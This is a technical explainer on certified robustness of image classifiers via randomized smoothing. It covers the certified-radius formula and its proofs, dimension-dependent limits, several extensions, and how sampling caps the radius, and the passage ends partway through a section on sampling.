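# Certifying the true class under randomized smoothing: the limits of single classifiers and the case for adding logical rules

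## What randomized smoothing certifies, and what certifying the true class takes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "gorilla". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. They are accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can still usually fool them by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers often measure the size of such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, by its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 could change one pixel by its full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

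Defences against these attacks are either empirical or certified. Empirical defences seem to work against the attacks that people have tried. The most successful is adversarial training, which finds adversarial images while the network is learning and adds them to its training set. But an attack that fails may simply have been too weak, and stronger attacks later broke many published defences. Certified defences provide a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the classifier's prediction on a given input.

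*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this kind of certificate as sound but not complete. If a certificate exists, the answer is stable, but without one, the input may be vulnerable or the proof may be too weak to show that it is safe.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing turns any ordinary model, called the base classifier, into a new one, called the smoothed classifier. Given an image, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to return after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. A finite number of noisy copies can only estimate these probabilities, so in practice one adds fresh noise to many copies of the image, runs the base classifier on each, and takes the class it returns most often.

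The procedure resists attack because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length near 194, while the attacks in question have a length around 1. The distribution of noisy copies around the attacked image therefore overlaps heavily with the distribution around the original, and the share of copies assigned to each class can change only a little. This argument doesn't depend on the base classifier's internal workings, so the method applies to networks of any size.

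Cohen and colleagues turned the overlap into an exact guarantee. Let pA be the top-class probability, the chance over the noise that the base classifier returns the winning class, and let pB be the same chance for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, so Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the votes therefore adds only about three quarters of a σ to the radius. The radius goes to infinity as pA goes to 1, but very slowly.

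With only two classes, pB equals 1 − pA, and because the bell curve is symmetric, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Cohen and colleagues use this shorter form even for datasets with a thousand classes, because it requires estimating only one probability. It treats all the remaining votes as if they belonged to a single rival class, so the certificate is still valid, but the radius can be smaller than the full formula gives. If the winning class has 0.60 of the votes and its strongest rival has 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ and the two-class form gives 0.25σ. When the winning class has less than half the votes, the two-class form gives no certificate.

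The probabilities in these formulas are shares of all the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that calculating them from only some of the copies can make the radius too large. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies, perhaps because the base classifier was unsure about them, and one label gets 90% of the rest. The reported probability is 0.9, but the probability to which the proof applies may be only 0.09. They construct a filter for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19 when it uses the filtered share, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10.

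### A constant answer and a correct one

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes this point to criticize how researchers usually present certificates. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, but papers tend to describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the smoothed classifier has mislabelled the image, the nearest input with a different label may be one it labels correctly. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified.

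Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. This classifier is useless, but the two-class formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.67σ.

A certificate is still useful to the person who deploys the model. If the certified radius of the image they receive is larger than any change an attacker could have made, the clean original lies within that radius and would have received the same label. The attacker therefore can't have changed the label, but the certificate doesn't show that the label is correct.

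Checking whether a prediction is correct requires the true class, the label that a person has assigned to the image. The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) also requires a correct prediction, defining robustness as zero for any misclassified input. The certified ratio is the share of images with a certified radius of at least r, whether or not they are labeled correctly.

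The certified ratio can be much higher than the certified accuracy. Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with σ = 0.5 and tested it on 2,048 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At radius 0.14 the certified ratio was 70.06% and the certified accuracy 56.08%, so about one in five certificates were for wrong answers. At radius 0.75 the figures were 45.54% and 41.12%, and the share of certificates for wrong answers fell to about one in ten. A larger model that first removes the noise from each copy certified more images at radius 0.75 (59.77%), but nearly one in five of those certificates were for wrong answers.

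Certifying the true class requires the label, which nobody has in deployment. An experimenter can therefore do it only on a labelled test set, and the result is an expected success rate on similar images.

### What "high confidence" refers to

The proposal to add logical rules comes from Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference). They train several smoothed models, called sensors, each to detect one class or attribute, such as a stop sign or an octagonal border. A reasoning component then combines the sensors' outputs with rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal". In the first version of this work, the preprint *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020), they already argued that rules often raise the chance that the certified answer is the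 true one.

Yang and colleagues go further in Appendix F of the NeurIPS paper, where they report an experiment on PrimateNet, a set of 18 primate categories taken from ImageNet. They conclude that their pipeline can certify the true class with high confidence, which they describe as "challenging for current certified robustness approaches for single ML models". Whether this is challenging for single models depends on what "high confidence" means, and the smoothing literature uses "confidence" in at least three ways.

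**Statistical confidence** is the chance that the certificate is valid. Since the probabilities are estimated from a finite sample of noisy copies, an unlucky sample could produce a radius that is too large. Cohen and colleagues capped the chance of this error at 0.1% for each input, so their certificates have 99.9% confidence. The claim would be false in this sense, because single smoothed classifiers reached 99.9% in 2019, and in Yang and colleagues' road-sign experiments both the pipeline and the single-model baseline have certificates at that level. A certificate with 99.9% statistical confidence may still have a tiny radius or be for the wrong label.

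**Top-class probability**, which *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* calls "prediction confidence", measures how consistently the base classifier votes on noisy copies of the unattacked image. For a given σ, it determines the two-class radius. It is easily confused with the score that a network attaches to each prediction. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that ordinary smoothing counts a vote with a score of 51% the same as one with 99%. A class could win 95% of the votes, and therefore a large radius, even if each of those votes had a low score. Kumar and colleagues therefore average the scores instead of counting votes, and Yang and colleagues define their smoothed sensors in the same way.

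**Margin under attack** is the gap between the true class and its strongest rival under the worst-case attack. Yang and colleagues call this gap the robustness margin. The sentence in Appendix F comments on a histogram of it, so their claim should be tested using this definition.

### The margin under attack

The calculation rests on a bound that holds in both directions. Suppose the base classifier gives some class the probability p on noisy copies of the clean image, and an attacker then makes a change of ℓ2 size at most C. The new probability of that class lies between

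Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ).

To compute the bounds, we convert the probability p into standard deviations, move down for the lower bound or up for the upper bound by the size of the attack divided by σ, and convert back. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same bounds hold if p is an average score between 0 and 1. The margin under attack is the lower bound for the true class minus the highest upper bound among the wrong classes. If it is positive, the smoothed classifier gives the right answer under any attack within the budget.

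Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.99 and its only rival has 0.01. In standard deviations, these are 2.33 and −2.33. An attack of size σ moves them to 1.33 and −1.33. These convert back to probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, a margin of about 0.82. The table shows the same image under stronger attacks, and its last column gives the margin for an image that starts at 0.90 against 0.10.

| Attack size C | True class, at least | Rival, at most | Margin (0.99 against 0.01) | Margin (0.90 against 0.10) |
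|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5σ | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| σ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 1.5σ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| 2σ | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.53 |
| 2.5σ | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.14 | −0.78 |

The margin reaches zero where the two shifted values meet, which happens at C = R, the certified radius. R is 2.33σ for the first image and 1.28σ for the second. Under the full formula, the margin at C is therefore positive exactly when the label is correct and its certified radius is above C. The margin also measures the remaining gap between the two values, which is very small when C is just below R.

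Cohen and colleagues describe an attack that uses that room. It stays just inside the certified radius and pushes the winning class down to slightly over half the votes. The certificate still holds because the label has not changed, but a system that decides from a modest number of noisy copies can no longer distinguish the winner from the runner-up and will often abstain. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a set lead.

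With two classes, requiring a margin of at least 0.5 reduces every certified radius by 0.67σ. The image with a true-class probability of 0.99 keeps 1.65σ of its 2.33σ, the image at 0.90 keeps 0.61σ of its 1.28σ, and an image at 0.75 has nothing left. On PrimateNet, Yang and colleagues plotted margins for attacks of σ and 2σ. With two classes, a single smoothed classifier needs a true-class probability above 0.84 to have any margin at σ and above 0.977 to have any at 2σ. For a margin of 0.5, the thresholds are 0.953 and 0.996. Base classifiers have to reach these thresholds on very noisy images, so the word "challenging" is reasonable for the 2σ attack and less obviously so for the σ attack.

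### The reason offered

Yang and colleagues suggest in their introduction that "one potential reason" for the difficulty is that existing methods learn only from a training set and never use outside knowledge, such as the shape of a stop sign, whereas people have such knowledge and are not fooled. In their review of related work, they say more firmly that certifying a single model, or an ensemble of models without rules, is very hard because "there is no additional information that can be utilized". They do not derive this explanation from the bounds.

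Part of it is correct. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from the class probabilities alone, so a better certificate for the same probabilities needs further information. But that information can come from the model itself. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a base classifier with a score of 0.55 for one class on every noisy copy. A bound that uses only the average has to allow for the worst case, a score of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the others, so it certifies a radius of just 0.13σ. A bound that also uses the spread of the scores can certify any radius, because no noisy copy has a low score for an attacker to exploit. In their experiments on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they used the spread of one model's scores, with no rule about what the images show, and certified significantly larger radii within which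 the average score stays above a chosen threshold.

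## Proofs: how large a radius one smoothed classifier can have

The radius formula depends only on the noise level σ and the top-class probability pA. Its proof shows why the formula requires no other information about the base classifier, and why the radius is so much shorter than the noise.

### The worst base classifier is linear

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base classifier returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of an image x, with pA above one half. After an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A if the base classifier returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Nobody can check this directly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues fix δ and consider every possible base classifier that returns A on at least pA of the noisy copies of x. Among these, they look for the one that returns A least often on the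 noisy copies of x + δ. If that classifier still returns A on more than half of them, the real base classifier does too.

The copies of x and the copies of x + δ have the same distribution except for its centre. At a point z, the density of the second distribution divided by that of the first is exp(δ·z/σ² + c), where c is the same for every z. This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. Points on the side of x away from x + δ are therefore more common among copies of the clean image than among copies of the attacked one.

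The worst classifier assigns label A to points in order of increasing ratio until they hold a share pA of the copies of x. These points add the least to A's share at x + δ for what they add at x. Because the ratio depends only on position along δ, the points labeled A fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the worst classifier is linear.

No other base classifier that meets the same bound pA at x can give A a smaller share at x + δ. Let S be this flat-sided region, let t be the density ratio on its boundary, and let F be the region where some other classifier returns A. Points in F but outside S have a ratio above t, and points in S but outside F have a ratio of at most t. Replacing S with F therefore changes A's share at x + δ by at least t times the change in its share at x. The change at x is zero or positive, because F also contains at least a share pA of the noisy copies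 of x. So F contains at least as large a share of the noisy copies of the attacked image as S does. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of δ, the noise has standard deviation σ, so the boundary of S must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by the length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, and A's share falls to

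Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This worst-case share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius. For example, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 from the image. An attack of length 0.3 leaves the image 0.34, or 0.68σ, from the boundary, and A still gets at least 75% of the votes. At length 0.64, the worst-case share falls to 50%.

With more than two classes, the worst case has two parallel boundaries. Class A fills the side away from the attack, the runner-up fills the opposite side, and the other classes lie in between. The attack lowers A's share and raises the runner-up's, and the two are equal at the radius the full formula gives.

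### No larger radius from the same probabilities

The same construction proves that the formula is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues show that the worst-case base classifier for that direction has exactly the observed class probabilities, but its smoothed answer changes under the perturbation. Someone who knows only the class probabilities can't rule out this classifier, and so can't certify any larger region that contains the ball of radius R. Earlier proofs for Gaussian noise, by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii. Because the new formula is tight, a larger radius now requires a higher top-class probability, more noise or more information, rather than a better inequality.

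The table shows what a higher probability is worth.

| Top-class probability | Votes for other classes | Radius divided by σ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 in 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.93 | 1.86 |

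Each tenfold cut in the share of wrong votes adds less to the radius than the one before, first 1.04σ, then 0.76σ, then 0.63σ. A radius of 5σ would require a base classifier that errs on only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. In practice, the number of copies a system can test caps the certified radius at a lower value.

More noise helps only while the base classifier can still classify the noisy copies correctly. Take two images of different classes at an ℓ2 distance of 4. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no base classifier can classify noisy copies of both correctly with a probability above Φ(2/σ) for each. That limit is 0.977 at σ = 1, 0.841 at σ = 2 and 0.691 at σ = 4. In every case, the largest radius that both images can have is 2, half the distance between them, because the lower probability exactly offsets the effect of the extra noise on the radius.

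### The radius beside the length of the noise

The typical length of the noise is σ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. At σ = 0.5 this is 194 for an ImageNet image, as already given, but only about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates. At a top-class probability of 0.99 the certified radius is 1.16 for both, which is about 1/24 of the noise length on CIFAR-10 and 1/167 on ImageNet.

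The gap arises because the noise is spread over all the coordinates, so its length grows with the size of the image, while the proof depends only on the part of the noise along the attacker's perturbation δ. That part has standard deviation σ however large the image is.

The ℓ2 radius can also suggest more protection than it gives. Many attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, instead of the ℓ2 length. If each of the d coordinates changes by at most e, the ℓ2 length is at most e√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R protects against any change of less than R/√d per coordinate. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore protects against changes of less than 4.6 of the 255 brightness levels per coordinate on CIFAR-10, but only 0.66 on ImageNet, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. To cover a change of 8 levels in every coordinate, an ImageNet classifier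 would need an ℓ2 radius of about 12.

### Whether other noise could do better

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, so one might hope that a different distribution would do better against changes to every pixel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved a limit for all noise whose coordinates are independent draws from one continuous distribution, symmetric around zero, with standard deviation σ. They use the ℓp norms, a family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When pA is at least one half, the largest ℓp radius that anyone can certify from the class probabilities is at most

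σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all d coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every coordinate by e raises the sum by e·d, so a change of the order of σ/√d per coordinate is enough to alter the answer.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For ℓ2 the exponent of d is zero, so the theorem's limit does not shrink as images grow. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the ℓ∞ limit is 2.3 brightness levels per coordinate. Gaussian noise already certifies 0.76, so a better choice of independent noise could improve this by a factor of three at most.

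The limit can be much lower with uniform noise. Kumar and colleagues show that if the noise is uniform over a fixed interval in each coordinate, even the ℓ2 radius stays below 2√3σ/√d, whatever the class probabilities. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, that is less than 0.005. In many dimensions, a tiny diagonal shift moves a large part of the noise cube outside its old position, and the worst-case classifier returns a wrong class everywhere in the newly covered part.

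A broader theorem comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, who are a different group from the authors of the proposal to add logical rules. They allow any noise, including noise whose distribution changes from one input to the next. To exclude noise so wide that it wipes out the image, they define a useful smoothing scheme by two conditions for a problem with two classes:

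- If the base classifier gives a class a probability of at least 1/2 + s at some input, that class keeps at least 1/2 at every input within a distance ε.
- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose probabilities for a class differ by at least ℓ between them.

The second condition is weak, because it allows a different classifier for every pair of inputs. If it fails for every appreciable ℓ, no statistical test can tell the two noisy inputs apart. Yang, Duan and colleagues nevertheless prove that, when s is small enough relative to ℓ, ε can't exceed a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞ this limit again shrinks as 1/√d. For ℓ2 it doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. Gaussian noise matches the limit up to a constant factor.

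Their proof treats smoothing as a map that sends each input to a cloud of noisy copies. The first condition requires the clouds of nearby inputs to overlap heavily, and the second requires a test to be able to separate the clouds of distant inputs. A map that meets both conditions must roughly preserve distances, and results from high-dimensional geometry limit how closely the overlap between clouds can track ℓ∞ distance under any such map. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it describes how the limit changes with d but gives no maximum radius for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

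A 2021 theorem by Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues seems to contradict the constant ℓ2 limit. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it for continuous noise symmetric around the origin. The certified ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of the ball that contains slightly more than a fraction pA of the noise. They conclude that the certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

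For Gaussian noise, the limit on the ℓ2 radius shrinks as d grows only if the total length of the noise stays the same, which means lowering σ. Almost all Gaussian noise in many dimensions has a length close to σ√d, so the ball in the theorem has a radius of about σ√d. The two factors of √d cancel, and the limit is about 5σ for an image of any size. Xia and colleagues plot the limit with σ set to 1/√d, which keeps the noise length fixed. But a designer has no obvious reason to lower the noise on larger images, and Cohen and colleagues argue for raising it.

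### Raising the noise with the resolution

A hummingbird at 224 by 224 pixels remains recognizable under noise that hides it at 56 by 56. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling the height and width of the images can double the certified radius. They start with a classifier for small images, smoothed with noise of standard deviation σ, and build a new base classifier for the larger images. It averages each block of two by two pixels and passes the result to the old base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the new classifier can use noise of 2σ and still give the old one noisy images with the same distribution as before. The class probabilities therefore stay the same while the noise level doubles, which doubles the certified radius.

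This argument lets σ grow with the image instead of holding it fixed. The ℓ2 radius then grows too, but the change it allows per pixel does not, because √d grows by the same factor. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels raises the radius from 1.16 to 4.65, and both radii protect against a change of about 3.1 brightness levels in every pixel. In the two-condition theorem, the distances between images also grow. Two images that are 1 apart are 2 apart once every pixel becomes a block of four. The radius also doubles, so it remains the same fraction of the distance between images.

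The construction needs large images that contain the small ones. It ignores any detail that the higher resolution adds, which a better base classifier might use to tolerate more noise. For a fixed dataset, the designer can't freely increase the resolution of the original photographs, so the radius depends on how much noise a real network can tolerate.

### Using more than the class probabilities

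The tightness theorem considers every base classifier with the given class probabilities, and for some of them the true radius is much larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The base classifier returns class B on a short interval around zero and class A everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, A has a probability of 54% under the noise at zero. A's probability is higher at every other point because the noise falls in the interval less often. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1 at zero. Other intervals can make this certified radius arbitrarily small while the true radius remains infinite.

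More information about the base classifier could reveal the difference. Yang, Duan and colleagues describe this as a way around their theorem. They cite an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that uses many statistics of the base classifier but runs about 100 times slower.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient of the smoothed probability, which measures how fast A's share changes as the image moves in each direction. A linear base classifier has the steepest gradient possible for its class probability. If the measured gradient is shallower, the base classifier can't be the linear one from the proof, and the worst remaining case allows a larger radius. In the interval example, the gradient at zero is zero because the two sides are mirror images. The worst classifier with that gradient returns A in a slab around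 the image, and the certified radius rises from 0.1 to 0.43.

A zero gradient is the most favourable case. Solving their equations for it shows how much the gradient can add to an ordinary certificate.

| Top-class probability | Radius from the probability alone | Largest radius when the gradient is known too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

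The gradient can nearly triple a small radius but adds at most about a tenth to the radius at 0.99. Mohapatra and colleagues tested the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found only marginal gains against general ℓ2 attacks. The gains were larger against ℓ2 attacks confined to the image's red channel and against attacks measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

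Measuring the gradient also takes a lot of computation. Estimating all its coordinates directly would take around 10 billion noisy copies for one CIFAR-10 image and almost a trillion for one ImageNet image. Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by estimating only its ℓ2 length and its largest coordinate, using 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. For attacks that change every pixel slightly, however, their formula uses the sum of the absolute values of all the coordinates, and the number of copies required to estimate it still grows in proportion to d. They obtained a small improvement with 4 million copies per CIFAR-10 image.

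A certificate could in principle also use second and higher derivatives. Gaussian smoothing makes A's probability so regular that all its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. Knowing them all would be enough to compute exactly where that probability falls to one half, for attacks of any kind. The dimension theorems therefore don't apply to certificates of this type, though estimating so many derivatives for a real image is infeasible.

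Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, drop a different assumption, that the base classifier can be examined only with the noise used for prediction. They keep the smoothed classifier as it is, so accuracy on clean images doesn't change. At certification time they also add noise of other widths or shapes, record A's share under each, and search for the worst base classifier that matches every share. Each extra measurement can only remove candidates, so with exact shares the certificate never gets smaller.

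Their analysis shows that a certificate based on a single noise distribution can greatly underestimate robustness. They use uniform noise in a ball around the image and a base classifier that returns A everywhere except inside a cone with its tip at the image. As the cone narrows, the smoothed classifier becomes almost impossible to fool. But in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so even a slight shift leaves little overlap between the old ball and the new one. A certificate that uses only A's share of the vote under this noise must assume that the wrong class fills the new ball outside the overlap. As the dimension d grows, the vote it can guarantee for A falls towards zero, although the true vote is close to 100%.

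Ettedgui and colleagues also prove that measurements with enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as one likes to the true worst-case vote. The proof divides the space into a fine grid and examines each cell separately, so the number of distributions it needs grows exponentially with d. Two distributions are enough if the boundary is known in advance to be a cone with its tip at a known point. They leave practical certificates for networks to future work, because finding the worst classifier that matches several measurements is a hard optimization problem.

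### Smoothing two halves of an image

Xia and colleagues change the classifier itself by splitting each image's pixels into two smaller images, each covering the whole scene at a lower resolution, and training a separate base classifier for each. Both smaller images receive noise with standard deviation σ. The method then adds the two classifiers' probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

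With two classes, the radius takes a few lines to derive. Let A's probabilities be p₁ and p₂ on the two halves, and let an attack have length a on the pixels of one half and b on those of the other. In the worst case the probabilities fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − b/σ). Class A still wins if their sum is above 1. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this holds exactly when a + b is below σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The halves share no pixels, so the whole attack has length √(a² + b²), which is at least (a + b)/√2. The certified radius is therefore

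R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both probabilities equal p, the radius is √2 σΦ⁻¹(p), about 41% larger than ordinary smoothing gives for the same probability. This is because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between two sets of pixels, and changing one set has no effect on the vote that depends on the other. The larger radius is consistent with the tightness theorem, which assumes that nothing is known about the base classifier beyond its class probabilities. The proof here also uses the fact that each vote depends on only half of the pixels.

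However, each base classifier receives only part of the image. An ordinary smoothed classifier with a top-class probability of 0.99 has a radius of 2.33σ. The dual version has the same radius when both halves reach a probability of 0.95, and a smaller one if they fall below that. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so Xia and colleagues expect splitting the image to lose little. They report higher accuracy and larger certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

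They also claim that the dual method slows the decline with dimension, from 1/√d to 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of coordinates in the two halves. With equal halves this sum is 2.83/√d, so it declines at the same rate with a larger constant. If σ stays fixed, the corresponding limit rises from about 5σ to about 7σ and doesn't depend on the dimension. The dual method increases both the limit and the radius by a factor of √2.

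### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A system might also try to raise the top-class probability by discarding noisy copies that are hard for its base classifier to label. The ordinary formula assumes that every copy counts, so it can then overstate the radius, because an attack changes both the labels and the share of copies kept by the filter. For any vote share between 50% and 100% among the remaining copies, and any distance, however small, Khilji and colleagues construct a filter for which the label changes within that distance. Vote shares among the remaining copies therefore cannot certify any radius unless something is known about the filter.

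They fix this by counting the discarded copies. Let sA be the share of all copies that survive and receive label A, and sB the same share for the strongest rival, B. The full radius formula holds if sA and sB replace pA and pB. For the filter that discards nine copies in ten and leaves A with 90% of the rest, sA is 0.09. If B has the other survivors, sB is 0.01, and the radius is 0.49σ instead of the 1.28σ calculated from the filtered shares. A can win with only 9% of all copies because discarded copies don't count as votes for B.

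Knowing the filter's geometry can restore some of the lost radius. If the surviving copies fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the ordinary formula is valid with the filtered shares. For other regions, Khilji and colleagues use a limit on how widely the surviving copies spread around their average. In one example, with σ = 1, the filter keeps two thin bands, one on each side of the boundary between the classes. The true distance to the boundary is 0.1. The shares of all copies certify a radius of 0.041 and the spread limit certifies 0.095, while the formula with filtered shares gives 0.119, which is invalid because it exceeds the true distance. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, the spread limit certified more images than the shares of all copies did, without extra model runs.

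These results make filtered systems certifiable, but they don't raise the limits that apply when every noisy copy is counted. A fixed step that processes every noisy copy, such as a program that removes the noise, becomes part of the base classifier, so the ordinary proof still holds.

### From the worst case to a trained network

A worst-case certificate holds for every network with the measured class probabilities, even one that an attacker has studied in full. But it is not complete, so a small certified radius does not imply that an attack exists just outside it. Such an attack always exists for a two-class linear classifier, because smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and the certified radius equals the exact distance to its boundary, but no attack exists at any distance for the interval classifier. A trained network may resemble either classifier near a given image.

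Ettedgui and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise in balls of radius 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They proved that if the probability of the winning class rises when the ball grows slightly, the ordinary certificate must be smaller than the best possible one. When they increased the radius of the ball by 0.05, this probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The ordinary certificate is therefore often too pessimistic for uniform noise, but the test doesn't measure by how much and doesn't cover Gaussian noise.

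The small ℓ2 gains from gradient information are weak evidence that the Gaussian certificates are close to the true radius, because at high probabilities the gradient could add only about a tenth to the certified radius even in the best case. A network's true radius could be far larger for reasons that can't be inferred from its class probability and gradient.

The limit for two images of different classes is stronger, because it applies to every network. If the noise makes their copies overlap, no training method can recover the lost information, and no valid certificate can give both images a radius of more than half the distance between them. The theorems about changes to every pixel are weaker in this respect. They show that some classifier with the measured probabilities would fail, such as the one that uses only the sum of the coordinates, but they don't imply that training produces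 such a classifier.

This affects any comparison between a single smoothed classifier and a system with several models and rules. The margin under attack is computed from the same worst-case bounds, so it may be larger because the system is harder to fool, or because the proof uses more information about a system that is no harder to fool than before.

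## Sampling statistics: how a finite number of noisy copies caps the radius

A system can only estimate the top-class probability from a finite number of noisy copies, so a valid certificate has to allow for the estimate being too high by chance. This allowance limits the radius however good the base classifier is.

### Choosing a class and counting its votes

Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses two batches of noisy copies. The base classifier first labels 100 copies, and the most frequent class becomes the candidate. It then labels 100,000 fresh copies, and the procedure counts how many are assigned to the candidate class. The second batch has to be fresh because the candidate's share of the first batch may be partly due to luck. If the first batch produces the wrong candidate, the procedure usually issues no certificate, because fewer than half of the fresh copies will normally be assigned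 to that class.

The next step uses Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method to turn the count into a lower bound on the candidate's true probability. Let α be the allowed failure probability, usually 0.001. If the candidate wins k of n copies, the bound is the probability p at which the chance of k or more wins is exactly α. At any lower p, that chance would be even smaller. For 99,000 wins in 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if the true probability were known to be 0.99.

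If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. To avoid this, the classifier must predict the candidate class on about 50,490 of 100,000 copies, or on 66 of 100. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Predicting a class without a radius takes much less computation, because the leading class only has to be clearly ahead of the second. At σ = 0.25, their prediction procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

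### What happens to the runner-up

The procedure uses the two-class form of the radius formula, which replaces the runner-up's probability with one minus the candidate's lower bound. This requires only one bound, so that bound can use the whole failure probability α.

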